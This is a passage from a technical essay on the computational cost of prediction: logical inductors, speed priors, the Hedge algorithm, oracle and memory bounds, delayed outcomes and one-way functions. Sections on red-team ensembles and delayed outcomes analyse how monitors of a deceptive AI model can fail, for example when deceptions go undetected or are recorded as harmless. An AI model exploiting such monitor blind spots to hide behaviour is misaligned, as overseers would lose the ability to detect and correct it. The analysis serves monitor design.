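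A second subroutine, MarketMaker, takes the firm's combined rule and searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. These gains add up to at most a dollar over all days, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can gain without limit.

To see why suitable prices exist, suppose the firm trades in only one statement, buying below 70 cents and selling above. At 70 cents it doesn't trade, so it gains nothing. If the firm would buy at any price, MarketMaker can charge a dollar, and the firm can't profit because a share pays at most a dollar. With many statements, the firm's order for one can depend on the prices of all the others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, then guarantees that some set of prices works for all of them at once. The theorem applies only if orders change continuously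 with the prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues require this of every trader in the class.

Requiring traders to be continuous also protects the market from diagonalisation. Suppose a statement says "The price of this statement on day n will be below 80 cents." It is true exactly when its price is below 80 cents, so a trader that bought below 80 cents and sold at any other price would profit every time. But that trader would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, which a continuous rule can't do. The market learns to price such statements closer and closer to 80 cents, and no continuous trader can keep profiting from the remaining error. The guarantee therefore holds partly because the traders are restricted, which matters when comparing how much computation this and other constructions need.

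MarketMaker finds its prices by brute-force search through all finite lists of prices that are fractions. For each list, it computes the firm's gain under every combination of true and false for the statements involved. If the firm trades in 30 statements, each list has about a billion combinations to check, and there are about 10⁶⁰ lists even with prices rounded to whole cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the total running time. It depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which their definitions leave open. They chose those definitions to make the theorems clear rather than to make the algorithm fast. They expect some trade-off between the time spent on each day's prices and the number of days before prices settle, but they leave it to others to work out. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

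They do prove one limit on how fast prices can settle, and it applies to every market that meets their standard, however much computation it uses. No program can take any provable statement and any level of accuracy, such as a price above 99 cents, and calculate a day after which the statement's price will always be that accurate.

The proof shows that such a program could determine which statements are provable. Given a statement, one would search in parallel for a proof and for a missed deadline, meaning a day on which the price is still too low although the deadline for that level of accuracy has passed. Whichever search succeeds settles the question. A provable statement has a proof and meets all its deadlines, so only the first search succeeds. If the statement isn't provable, its price settles below a dollar and eventually misses a deadline, so only the second succeeds. But logicians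 have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computations.

This limit applies to deadlines that cover every individual statement, but the market can still learn patterns quickly. If remote decimal digits of π are hard to predict, the market learns to price the statement that the n-th digit is a 7 at about 10 cents, long before it could compute the digit. The market may take longer than any computable deadline to price an isolated theorem accurately if the theorem belongs to no pattern that a trader using little compute could exploit.

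### Considering every short program from the start

Speed priors, which no polynomial-time program can compute in general, also cover every polynomial time limit at once. Filan and colleagues use the same search to compute their own speed prior and Schmidhuber's. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits, and each extra bit of length halves the number of steps a program gets. In phase 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 20-bit program gets one. The first 20 phases take about 40 million steps, and each later phase takes slightly more than twice as long as the one before. The search adds up the contributions of all programs that have written the given string, and stops when the programs it hasn't reached can no longer change the total by much.

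How soon the search can stop depends on the prior. Schmidhuber's prior penalises length more heavily, so a 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps contributes roughly one billionth, compared with one millionth under the newer prior. After k phases, the part of Schmidhuber's prior still missing is at most 2⁻ᵏ. Under the newer prior, the search can miss a great many very fast programs that are one bit too long, and together these might contribute about 1/(k + 1), which is still about one thousandth after 1,000 phases.

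The difference becomes enormous when the total is small, because Schmidhuber's version takes exponential time and the newer version takes doubly exponential time. Ignoring minor factors, Schmidhuber's version needs about 44 phases, or 1.5 × 10¹⁵ steps, to estimate the prior of an arbitrary 20-bit string to within 10%. The newer version needs about 21 million phases, and the number of steps has more than six million digits.

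If a polynomial-time program writes the string, its contribution keeps the total from becoming that small. For Schmidhuber's prior, the number of phases then grows only with the logarithm of that program's running time, so the search takes polynomial time. For the newer prior, the number of phases grows with the running time itself, and the search still takes exponential time.

The prior that takes more computation has a broader guarantee, which also covers random data if a program can estimate the true probabilities in polynomial time. On such data, the prior's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true probabilities by at most the order of √(n log n), or about 4,500 errors in a million bits, up to a constant factor. For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues could prove a useful bound only for sequences without randomness, and they suspect that the broader bound does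 not hold for it.

A predictor can cover all polynomial limits without taking exponential time. The betting pool could pair each program with a polynomial limit, as TradingFirm does, and add new pairs very slowly. Its running time would exceed every polynomial, as diagonalisation requires, but only slightly. A speed prior has the advantage of taking every short program into account from the first bit. Suppose a 100-bit program writes a sequence, taking n² steps to reach the n-th bit. By Filan and colleagues' loss bound, their prior makes fewer than 200 mistakes in the first million bits. A betting pool that listed programs by length would have to add about 2¹⁰⁰ shorter ones first, and its schedule would not reach the right program until bit 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰.

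### A small surcharge means a long wait

The auction is subject to the same trade-off. To make the surcharge extremely small, its designer could let the number of active strategies grow like log₂ log₂ t. At round 65,536, the auction would then run four strategies, so if they are all equally fast, it would use about four times as much computation as one of them. If it had held a billion rounds per second since the Big Bang, it would now be running six strategies, and the tenth would not join until round 2¹⁰²⁴.

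| Strategies active at round t | Active at round 65,536 | Tenth strategy joins at round | Hundredth strategy joins at round |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 65,536 | 10 | 100 |
| log₂ t | 16 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| log₂ log₂ t | 4 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ |

The surcharge and the delay are inverse functions of each other, so the more slowly the surcharge grows, the faster the delay grows. A theorem that allows the surcharge to grow arbitrarily slowly therefore also allows the delay for a given strategy to become arbitrarily long. Even in the first row of the table, the delay is long if the list contains all programs in order of length, because most short programs are useless and the good ones are scattered among them.

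This is possible because the theorems concern the long run. An agent that picked the worst option in each of its first trillion rounds could still meet the promise standard. If a logical inductor's prices were replaced with random numbers for the first trillion days, the market would still satisfy Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion. The betting pool's guarantee holds after every bit, but it is no use against a given program until some time after that program has joined. All these guarantees allow any finite number of early failures, and they don't limit how much those failures harm someone who relies on the predictor.

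A designer who already has some idea which strategies matter can shorten the wait by putting them first in the list. The theorems hold for any order, so this doesn't weaken the long-run guarantee. But the good early performance comes from the designer's knowledge, not from the guarantee.

A predictor can also compute less by competing with a narrower class of strategies. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) measures a sequence's complexity by its structure, such as the size of the smallest automaton (a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states) that generates it. It then looks for predictors whose number of mistakes is proportional to that complexity, up to logarithmic factors. When a sequence's complexity grows very slowly, so does the computation per bit. Such a mistake bound applies to finite sequences, so it gives users some idea of how many mistakes to expect before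 the predictor becomes reliable. This approach helps little with sequences that are easy to compute but have a complicated structure by these measures.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) restricts the source of the data and gives a low-regret algorithm whose running time depends only polynomially on that of the process generating the data. An exponential-time algorithm would have regret of order d log T + dK, where T is the number of rounds, d measures how rich the class is, and K is roughly the length of the shortest efficient program for the process. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can sample possible continuations of the data from a universal distribution, which is a weighted mixture of all efficient processes. Such samples might otherwise have reduced the fast algorithm's dependence on d.

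## What does it cost to match the best of many known strategies?

A predictor whose rivals form a known, finite list can run all of them from the first item, so it never has to wait for the right one to be added. Computer scientists call these strategies experts, even if they predict badly. In each of T rounds, all N experts give advice and the predictor follows one of them. It then learns every expert's loss for that round, a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark for regret is the single expert with the lowest total loss over all T rounds.

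If one expert is always right, a predictor can follow the majority vote of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half of those experts drop out, so the predictor makes at most nine mistakes with 1,000 experts and at most 19 with a million. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes this method, the halving algorithm, as folklore.

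### Hedge

Usually no expert is perfect, and a rule that drops experts after one mistake would soon have none left. An algorithm called Hedge lowers their weight instead. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives these steps:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
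3. When the losses arrive, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ε·loss), where ε is a small positive constant, and go back to step 2.

For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, a good choice of ε is about 0.074. Each mistake then reduces an expert's weight by about 7%, so an expert with 100 more mistakes than another has about 1/1,700 of the other's weight.

Hedge's expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). The proof follows the total weight of all the experts, which starts at N. The total can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which is e^(−εL*) if L* is that expert's total loss. On the other hand, a round in which Hedge has an expected loss of ℓ multiplies the total by at most e^(−εℓ + ε²/8). If L is Hedge's expected loss over all T rounds, combining these two facts gives

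L − L* ≤ (ln N)/ε + εT/8

The first term is large if Hedge adjusts its weights too slowly to find the best expert, and the second is large if it adjusts them too much after a single loss. Setting ε to √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, each term is about 93, so their sum is about 186.

| Experts | Regret bound over 10,000 items | Regret per item | Expert runs in total |
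|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 186 | 1.9% | 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | 263 | 2.6% | 10 billion |
| 10¹² | 372 | 3.7% | 10¹⁶ |

Increasing the number of experts from a thousand to a trillion only doubles the bound, but it multiplies the number of runs by a billion.

The bound is also close to the best possible. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) credit it to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues and show in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an opponent can force nearly that much regret on Hedge. The opponent splits the experts into two teams that win in alternate rounds. Whenever one team is a win ahead, Hedge puts slightly more weight on it, just before the other team draws level. Near the end, one expert starts to win every round, and Hedge takes time to shift its weight to that expert.

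No other algorithm can do much better when there are many experts. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes experts that all guess by tossing fair coins. Any algorithm that follows them is wrong half the time on average, but the best expert in hindsight is the luckiest one. Among 1,000 coin-tossers over 10,000 rounds, the luckiest makes about 160 fewer mistakes than average. So an algorithm with a regret of 160 may not have overlooked a skilled expert, because the expert it is compared with was chosen afterwards and may only have been lucky.

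### Fewer runs per item

Hedge needs every expert's loss in every round, so if all N experts take equally long to run, Hedge takes about N times as long as one of them. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, asked how far an algorithm can reduce this factor. They measured the total time an algorithm needs to bring its average regret below a given target. In general, this time is of order N, because the only way to learn about an expert is to run it.

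Hazan and Koren then gave the algorithm an optimisation oracle, a black box that takes any list of past rounds and returns the expert with the lowest loss on them in a single step. Training a model on stored data plays roughly this role in machine learning. With the oracle, the total time falls to order √N, and they proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm concentrates on leaders, the experts that have had the lowest total loss at some point. The lead can change in every round, so the algorithm runs many small variants of Hedge on the most recent leaders, each looking back over a different length of time, and one more variant chooses among them. This works if there are at most about √N leaders. In case there are more, the algorithm also samples somewhat more than √N experts at random, one of which is probably among the last √N leaders.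 Competing with that expert keeps the regret low until that expert takes the lead, and from then on few enough leaders remain.

For a million experts, √N is only 1,000, but the reduction in computation is hard to achieve at that size. With Hazan and Koren's stated constants, their algorithm is guaranteed an average regret below 10% only after more than 250 billion rounds. Hedge is guaranteed the same after 691 rounds, or 691 million expert runs. The new algorithm may do better in practice than its guarantee, but the guarantees show an advantage only with far more experts.

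Even √N is a lot compared with what an algorithm using the same oracle needs in ordinary statistical learning, where examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. That algorithm needs only on the order of log N examples, and for a million experts the natural logarithm is about 14. Hazan and Koren's game is harder because the opponent can choose any sequence of losses, so past rounds may be little help in predicting future ones.

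*Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) shows that one oracle call per round is enough if the cases are random, even when the losses are not. Each case comes from a fixed but unknown distribution, and an opponent who has seen the case and the whole history then chooses the losses. The algorithm adds random noise to the record of each past case, uses the oracle to find the expert that does best on the altered record, and follows that expert. Its regret is of order √(T log N), the same as Hedge's, apart from an extra factor of log² T. That factor is about 85 for 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is useful only over much longer runs. For an AI monitor, the assumption that cases come from a fixed distribution often fails, because the watched system can influence which cases come up.

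Calling the oracle every round may mean retraining a model for every item, but calling it only rarely can increase regret. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that can access a class only through an oracle. It proves that even for some very simple classes, a learner that makes Q calls over T items, with Q much smaller than √T, has a regret of order T/Q or more. With 100 calls over a million items, the regret is at least about 10,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. For a weaker oracle, which reports only whether some expert fits the record perfectly, *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (2025) shows that the number of calls has to grow in proportion to T.

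An algorithm without an oracle can still run just a few experts on each item. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that follows one expert and checks one other on each item. Its regret is about √(NT), apart from logarithmic factors, against an opponent that chooses all the losses in advance. No algorithm that checks a constant number of experts per item can do better. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 items, this is a regret of about 3,200 mistakes, compared with 186 for Hedge. To match Hedge's 1.9% per item, the algorithm would need about 2.9 million items. At two runs per item, that is 5.8 million runs, more than half of Hedge's 10 million.

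### Memory

Hedge also stores a weight for every expert. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues proved in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem* (2022) that an algorithm with an average regret of δ needs memory of order N/(δ²T). Achieving the lowest possible regret, with δ around 1/√T, therefore requires memory of order N. The bound holds even if the experts' advice and the right answers are drawn at random from the same distribution every day.

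*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) nearly matches this bound with an algorithm whose regret is about √(NT/S) when it has memory S. The algorithm keeps a small pool of experts, regularly adds a few at random, and runs an algorithm similar to Hedge on the pool. It drops an expert that has done no better than choosing, in hindsight, the best of the others in the pool for each stretch of time. With a million experts and a memory of 10,000, the regret over a million items is about 10,000, an average of 0.01 per item.

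This algorithm also saves time on each item, since its running time per round is proportional to its memory. But in this example it still takes about 10,000 steps on each of a million items, or ten billion in total. Hedge, the two-expert algorithm and the pool all need about N/δ² expert runs to reach an average regret of δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm that runs fewer experts at a time needs more items, so the total stays about the same. Woodruff and Zhou found a similar pattern in communication. When each expert's losses are scattered over s servers, their method sends roughly (N + s)/δ² bits.

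The problem is harder when the opponent can see which experts the algorithm followed in earlier rounds. Peng and Rubinstein proved that the average regret can then shrink to zero only if the memory is at least about √N. Hedge keeps its guarantee because it stores a weight for every expert and the opponent can't see its next random choice.

For AI monitors, storing the weights is a minor problem, because a million eight-byte weights fit in eight megabytes. The experts themselves may take up far more. A million separate ten-gigabyte models would fill ten petabytes, and the memory bounds exclude that storage.

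### Red-team testers as experts

A red-team ensemble is a set of human or automated testers that each look for a different kind of failure. If each tester marks every item as harmful or harmless, Hedge can combine them as experts. However, the bound of 186 mistakes is of little use if deception is rare. If 50 of the 10,000 items are deceptive, a monitor that never flags anything makes only 50 mistakes.

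A bound that depends on how well the best tester does is more useful here. Srinivas and colleagues quote one for a close variant of Hedge. If the best of N testers makes m mistakes, the variant's expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + ε)m + (ln N)/ε, for any ε up to one half. With 1,000 testers, a best tester that makes ten mistakes, and an ε of one half, the bound is about 29 mistakes.

Both bounds compare the ensemble with its best single member, but the members of a red team are supposed to have different strengths. Suppose there are ten kinds of deception with five cases of each, and every tester catches one kind. The best tester misses 45 of the 50 cases, so an ensemble with zero regret could miss 45 too. An ensemble that raises the alarm whenever any tester does would catch all 50. But if each of 1,000 testers independently raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless items, that ensemble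 would flag about 63% of the harmless items.

A designer can partly get around this problem by treating combinations of testers as additional experts. Ten testers form 1,023 groups, and each group gives a rule such as "flag the item if A, D or G flags it". Hedge's regret against the best of these rules is again at most about 186 over 10,000 items. Each item still needs only ten tester runs, because the rules all use the same ten verdicts. With 1,000 testers the obvious version of this method fails, because no computer could store a weight for each of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups.

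None of these methods helps against a deception that every tester and every combination would miss. The best expert then does badly, and the ensemble can do equally badly and still have zero regret. The guarantee covers only strategies close to some member of the ensemble.

A designer could try to cover every strategy that needs little compute by including every program up to some length. But the number of programs doubles with each additional bit. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of ordinary text. Hedge's regret against the best of them would be at most 592 over 10,000 items, or 5.9%, but it would have to run every program on every item. Hazan and Koren's method would reduce the total to the order of 10¹⁵ steps, but only with an oracle that finds the best of those programs in one step.

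In practice, an ensemble may also cover less than you would expect from its size, because its members make the same mistakes. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* compares extreme cases for a majority vote. If ten testers are each wrong on a different 10% of cases, the vote is always right, because at most one tester is wrong on any case. If all ten give identical verdicts, the vote is wrong on 10% of cases, as a single tester would be with a tenth of the runs. Testers built from the same underlying model probably fall between these extremes.

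For the cases in between, the textbook shows that the vote's error rate is at most four times the testers' average error rate, minus twice the rate at which two randomly chosen testers disagree. A designer can estimate the disagreement rate from ordinary traffic, but needs the true answers to estimate the average error rate.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Hedge also relies on true answers, since it lowers the weights of experts that turn out to be wrong. A weather forecaster learns the answer the next day, but an overseer may never discover a successful deception and may then record it as harmless.

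Wrong records can make Hedge favor the worse tester. Suppose tester A flags every deception, tester B never flags anything, and neither gives false alarms. If the overseer records 100 undetected deceptions as harmless, A appears to have made 100 mistakes and B none. With an ε of 0.074, A ends up with about 1/1,700 of B's weight. Hedge still has low regret measured against the records, as its theorem guarantees, but it now almost always follows B, which misses every deception.

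The overseer can avoid this for deceptions it plants itself, because it knows the right answer for those. Hedge then learns which testers are good at catching planted deceptions. The regret bound doesn't guarantee that those testers are also good at catching real ones. That depends on how similar the real deceptions are to the planted ones.

Outcomes that arrive late are less harmful than outcomes that never arrive, but they can also make any algorithm that relies on regret fail. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied this problem in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* while looking for a way to predict the results of computations too large to run. In their main example, forecasters predict a fair coin toss once before seeing the result, then predict a second toss ten times before seeing it, a third toss 100 times, and so on. The best forecast is always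 50%, which has a squared loss of 1/4 per prediction.

A gambler who always forecasts heads with certainty has a higher expected loss than a forecaster who always says 50%, but often has a lower actual loss. After four tosses, there have been 1,111 predictions, and the 50% forecaster has lost about 278 points. If the fourth toss comes up heads, the gambler has lost at most 111. If it comes up tails, a rival who always forecasts tails has lost at most 111. No forecaster can match both gamblers, so the average regret of every forecaster, including the best one, returns to at least 15% infinitely often.

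Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by counting fewer predictions. To compare two forecasters, it picks a case on which they clearly disagree, waits for the outcome, scores both, and only then picks another. In the coin example, no toss can count more than once, however often the forecasters predicted it. EvOp finds each forecaster's worst result against any rival, with a handicap for forecasters far down the list, and follows the forecaster whose worst result is least bad.

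Garrabrant and colleagues proved that EvOp's predictions converge to the best possible ones on any series of cases that meets two conditions. One forecaster on the list must already make the best possible predictions given the available information, and the outcome of every case it predicts must eventually arrive with probability 1. The proof also assumes that the outcomes are random, and that the loss function is smooth enough and penalises larger errors steeply enough, as squared loss does on probabilities. If the best forecaster on the list is good but not optimal, the theorem does not apply.

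Convergence can be extremely slow. In the coin example, 1,111,111 predictions include only seven tosses, so EvOp can score two forecasters against each other at most seven times. If delays grow faster, so does the waiting time. The authors say their bounds on convergence speed are worse than weak.

Suppose an AI model repeats one hidden behaviour in 100,000 cases before an investigation uncovers it. EvOp could use only one of those cases to compare two monitors, because both monitors judged all 100,000 before the first outcome arrived. If no investigation ever uncovers the behaviour, the second condition fails for any monitor that judges those cases, and EvOp may never learn to follow that monitor, however accurate it is.

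## Can a cheap strategy be far harder to predict than to run?

The auction and the betting pool need only slightly more computation than the strategies they compete with. But their guarantees compare them only with other efficient strategies, and on some data no efficient strategy does well. If a standard cryptographic assumption is true, a polynomial-time program can generate bits that no polynomial-time predictor guesses correctly much more than half the time. Predicting the bits then takes more computation than generating them, by a factor that exceeds every polynomial.

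### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Multiplying two 309-digit primes by long multiplication takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications. The product has about 2,048 bits, and no published method can recover the two primes from it in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. This makes multiplication a candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) requires that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the function. It also requires that any efficient algorithm that tries to find an input matching a given output succeeds with a probability that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c, where n is the length of the input. A function fails this test if an efficient algorithm can invert one output in a thousand, however long the input. Other candidates come from discrete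 logarithms and from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could break the candidates that rely on factoring or discrete logarithms.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) defines it as secure if every efficient test accepts its output almost as often as it accepts truly random bits, with a difference that falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. Cryptographers can build a secure generator from any one-way function, and secure generators exist only if one-way functions do.

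A predictor that did well on the generator's output would itself be such a test. If it guessed 51% of the bits correctly, it would get about 51,000 right in a string of 100,000. On truly random bits it would get about 50,000 right, and would rarely be off by more than a few hundred. Counting its correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits, so the generator would not be secure.

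In the diagonal argument, each predictor fails on a sequence built from its own guesses. Here, a single generator, written without reference to any predictor, defeats all polynomial-time predictors on typical seeds. Scriven's argument couldn't show that there is an avoider no predictor can predict, but a one-way function provides something close to one if predictors are limited to polynomial time.

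The difficulty is entirely computational. With a 128-bit seed there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible sequences, and the halving algorithm, with one expert for each seed, would make at most 128 mistakes. But it would have to run the generator on every seed. At a billion billion seeds per second, trying them all once would take about 11 trillion years.

### Matching rivals without predicting the source

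This doesn't contradict the betting pool's small computational overhead. On pseudorandom bits, efficient bettors that don't have the seed can't make money, so the pool can match them without predicting anything. The class also contains programs with the right seed built in, and the pool's guarantee covers those too. But the pool adds programs one at a time, and it might have to add about 10³⁸ others before it reaches the right one.

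If one-way functions exist, a better design can't remove this delay while keeping the computation low. Suppose a predictor could learn the sequence of any efficient program, with both its mistakes and its running time growing only polynomially with the program's length. A generator with its seed built in is a short program, so the predictor would soon predict most of the generator's bits correctly, and the generator would be insecure. Filan and colleagues' speed prior makes few mistakes on such sequences, but only by using exponential time.

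### Prediction without one-way functions

If one-way functions don't exist, an efficient predictor can do nearly as well as possible on the typical output of any efficient source, at least for some sequence lengths. This follows from a theorem that Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, give a modern statement of it. Let M be a sampler, an efficient program that turns a random string r into an output M(r). An extrapolator N receives the output and returns a random string that could have produced it. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every sampler M and every polynomial p, there is an efficient N such that for infinitely many n the pairs

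(r, M(r)) and (N(M(r)), M(r))

are within 1/p(n) of each other in statistical distance. If that distance is 1/1,000, no test can give a positive verdict on one pair more than 0.1 percentage points more often than on the other, however much computation it uses. The theorem is that universal extrapolation is possible exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

Half of the proof is easy because an extrapolator for the sampler that computes a function on a random input also inverts that function. So if every sampler has an extrapolator, no function is one-way. The converse is harder to prove because an extrapolator has to choose almost evenly among all the inputs that fit, while an inverter might always return the same one even when thousands fit.

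A predictor can apply an extrapolator to the bits so far. The extrapolator returns a seed from which the source produces those bits, and running the source further from that seed gives a possible next bit. If 700 out of 1,000 such seeds lead to a 1, the predictor gives a 1 a probability of 70%. On typical sequences, this is close to the best forecast anyone could make from the source's program and the bits so far.

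The phrase "infinitely many n" weakens the result considerably. A one-way function has to be hard to invert at every sufficiently large length, so a function that is easy to invert at lengths 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and hard at all others, doesn't qualify. If all functions were like this, one-way functions wouldn't exist, but extrapolators might work only at rare lengths. The circuit can also differ for each length, and the theorem doesn't show how to find it. So even if one-way functions don't exist, there may be no practical predictor.

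Chakraborty and colleagues use extrapolation to study zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each such system has an efficient program that fakes convincing proofs of true statements. If one-way functions didn't exist, an extrapolator could run this program backwards to find a fake that fits a genuine random string that the prover and verifier share. Checking whether the verifier accepts the fake would help decide whether the statement is true. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that if certain problems are hard in the worst case, even quite unreliable zero-knowledge proofs for them require one-way functions.

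Efficient prediction also makes efficient compression possible. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) proves that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can compress the typical output of any efficient sampler almost to the theoretical limit, again at infinitely many lengths. A string that the sampler outputs with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ gets a description of about 100 bits, plus a term that grows logarithmically with the string's length.

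### Short descriptions that bettors can't use

If one-way functions exist, a sequence can have a short description and still look random to every efficient bettor. Nandakumar and colleagues proved this by comparing two measures of how much information a sequence contains.

The first measure uses their betting games, in which a winning stake grows by a factor of 2ˢ, and is the lowest s at which some polynomial-time bettor can still win without limit. The second takes the length of the shortest polynomial-time program that writes the first n bits, divided by n, and is the lowest level that this ratio keeps returning to as n grows. Both measures are one half for the earlier example, with a 0 at every second position and random bits elsewhere, because a program has to store only the random bits.

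The betting measure is never lower than the description measure. In 2004, Hitchcock and Vinodchandran asked whether the two are always equal, as they are when programs and bettors both have unlimited time or both have polynomial memory. Nandakumar and colleagues showed that the two can differ if one-way functions exist, and that the gap can be arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.9, efficient programs can write arbitrarily long initial stretches of the sequence from descriptions about a tenth as long, but no efficient bettor can win if winning stakes are multiplied by less than about 1.87.

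The proof builds sequences from blocks that double in length, with a fresh random seed for each block. If each seed is an eighth as long as its block, a 128-bit seed produces a block of 1,024 bits, and a 256-bit seed produces the next 2,048. The seeds must keep growing, because otherwise a polynomial-time predictor could eventually try every possible seed.

Suppose an efficient bettor won on a substantial share of these sequences. Its capital would have to grow by a huge factor within single blocks, for example by 2¹⁰² in a block of 1,024 bits. In a fair game on truly random bits, the chance of multiplying one's capital by some factor is at most one divided by that factor, so the chance here is at most 2⁻¹⁰². On the generator's output, the chance would be at least about 1 in 120, if 1,024 is one of the infinitely many block lengths at which the bettor does well. Anyone could then distinguish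 the generator's output from random bits by checking the bettor's capital, so the generator would be insecure.

Nandakumar and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If an efficient source with short seeds defeats efficient bettors in this way, then some functions are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily at every large length.

### Tests that are easier to run than to pass

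Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, ask how much computation a forecaster needs to pass a test without knowing anything about the source of the outcomes. Their tests take a finite series of probability forecasts and outcomes, then pass or fail the forecaster. A good test passes anyone who knows the true probabilities, except with a small probability ε. Sandroni proved in 2003 that for every good test, some forecaster who knows nothing about the source also passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the outcomes. His theorem doesn't limit how much that forecaster computes, so testing forecasters may not be as pointless as the theorem makes it seem.

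Fortnow and Vohra first show that a forecaster can't always pass a test that uses somewhat more computation than it does. The test runs the forecaster to find a sequence in which the forecaster gives each bit a probability of at most one half. If that sequence occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it a total probability below ε. This is another use of diagonalisation, and it needs no unproved assumption.

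The second test runs in linear time, but a forecaster that always passes it must be able to factor large numbers. The outcomes spell out a number m in binary, followed by a list of its supposed prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If the list is right, the forecaster fails if the probability it gave to that list, once m was known, was below ε. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities fails with probability less than ε, because it fails only when the correct list appears despite having a true probability below ε.

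An uninformed forecaster has to allow for a source that always writes the correct factors, so for every m it must give the correct list a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then factor m by sampling lists from the forecaster's probabilities and checking each one. If ε is 5%, 60 samples include the correct list about 95% of the time.

A third test, also linear-time, replaces the factors with a conversation in which a prover convinces a verifier of the answer to a hard problem. A forecaster that always passed could play the prover and so solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Fortnow and Vohra think this makes Sandroni's theorem largely irrelevant to practical forecasting.

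For tests based on factoring, a source with modest computing power can produce the factors. Fortnow and Vohra's source picks two large primes at random, writes their product, and then writes the primes. It only has to multiply, while a forecaster has to factor the product to pass the test.

A forecaster who answers 50% for every bit fails the test on this source. With two primes of about 1,024 bits each, that answer gives the correct factors a probability of about 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸. On pseudorandom bits, the same answer passes every efficient test, as in Dwork and colleagues' example of the medical board. The results differ because anyone can check the factors once they arrive, but no efficient test can distinguish pseudorandom bits from random ones without the seed.

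### What a language model learns from pseudorandom text

Large language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Fortnow models them as polynomial-time computable distributions, meaning that a family of polynomial-size circuits, with the trained weights built in, can calculate the probability of any next bit. A neural network has only about a hundred layers, but a model can compute for longer by writing out its reasoning or running code. The model never gives any string a probability of zero, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a positive probability.

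This excludes some sources that are easy to run. A program can easily pick a random x and write f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. But a circuit that could calculate the probability of each next bit after f(x) could work out x, and so invert f. Fortnow and Vohra's source of primes has the same structure.

Suppose an efficient model is trained on the output of a pseudorandom generator. Fortnow's main theorem is that if the model's average logarithmic loss on that output is no higher than the loss of tossing fair coins, its probabilities must be almost exactly those of fair coins. For 1,000-bit strings generated from a 128-bit seed, coin-tossing probabilities lose 1,000 bits per string, while a predictor with unlimited computation would lose about 128, roughly the length of the seed. An efficient model can eliminate almost none of that 872-bit difference, however it is trained.

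The proof uses the model's loss as a test. No model has a lower average loss than fair coins on truly random strings. If a model's average loss on pseudorandom strings is no higher than that of fair coins, its average loss on random strings must be nearly the same as on pseudorandom ones, because otherwise measuring the loss would distinguish the two kinds of string. The model therefore does almost as well as fair coins on random strings, which is possible only if its probabilities are close to those of fair coins.

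Fortnow sees this as a strength of machine learning, since a model can treat as random anything too complicated to compute. But an efficient model can exist that no efficient training method can find. Suppose f is a cipher that can be reversed with a secret key. A small circuit with the key built in can predict x from f(x), but learning that circuit from examples would mean breaking the cipher.

### Which results need the assumption

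| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Every predictor fails on some sequence that takes slightly more computation to write | Nothing unproved |
| The auction and the betting pool match all efficient rivals with a small surcharge | Nothing unproved |
| A forecaster that always passes the factoring test can factor | Nothing unproved |
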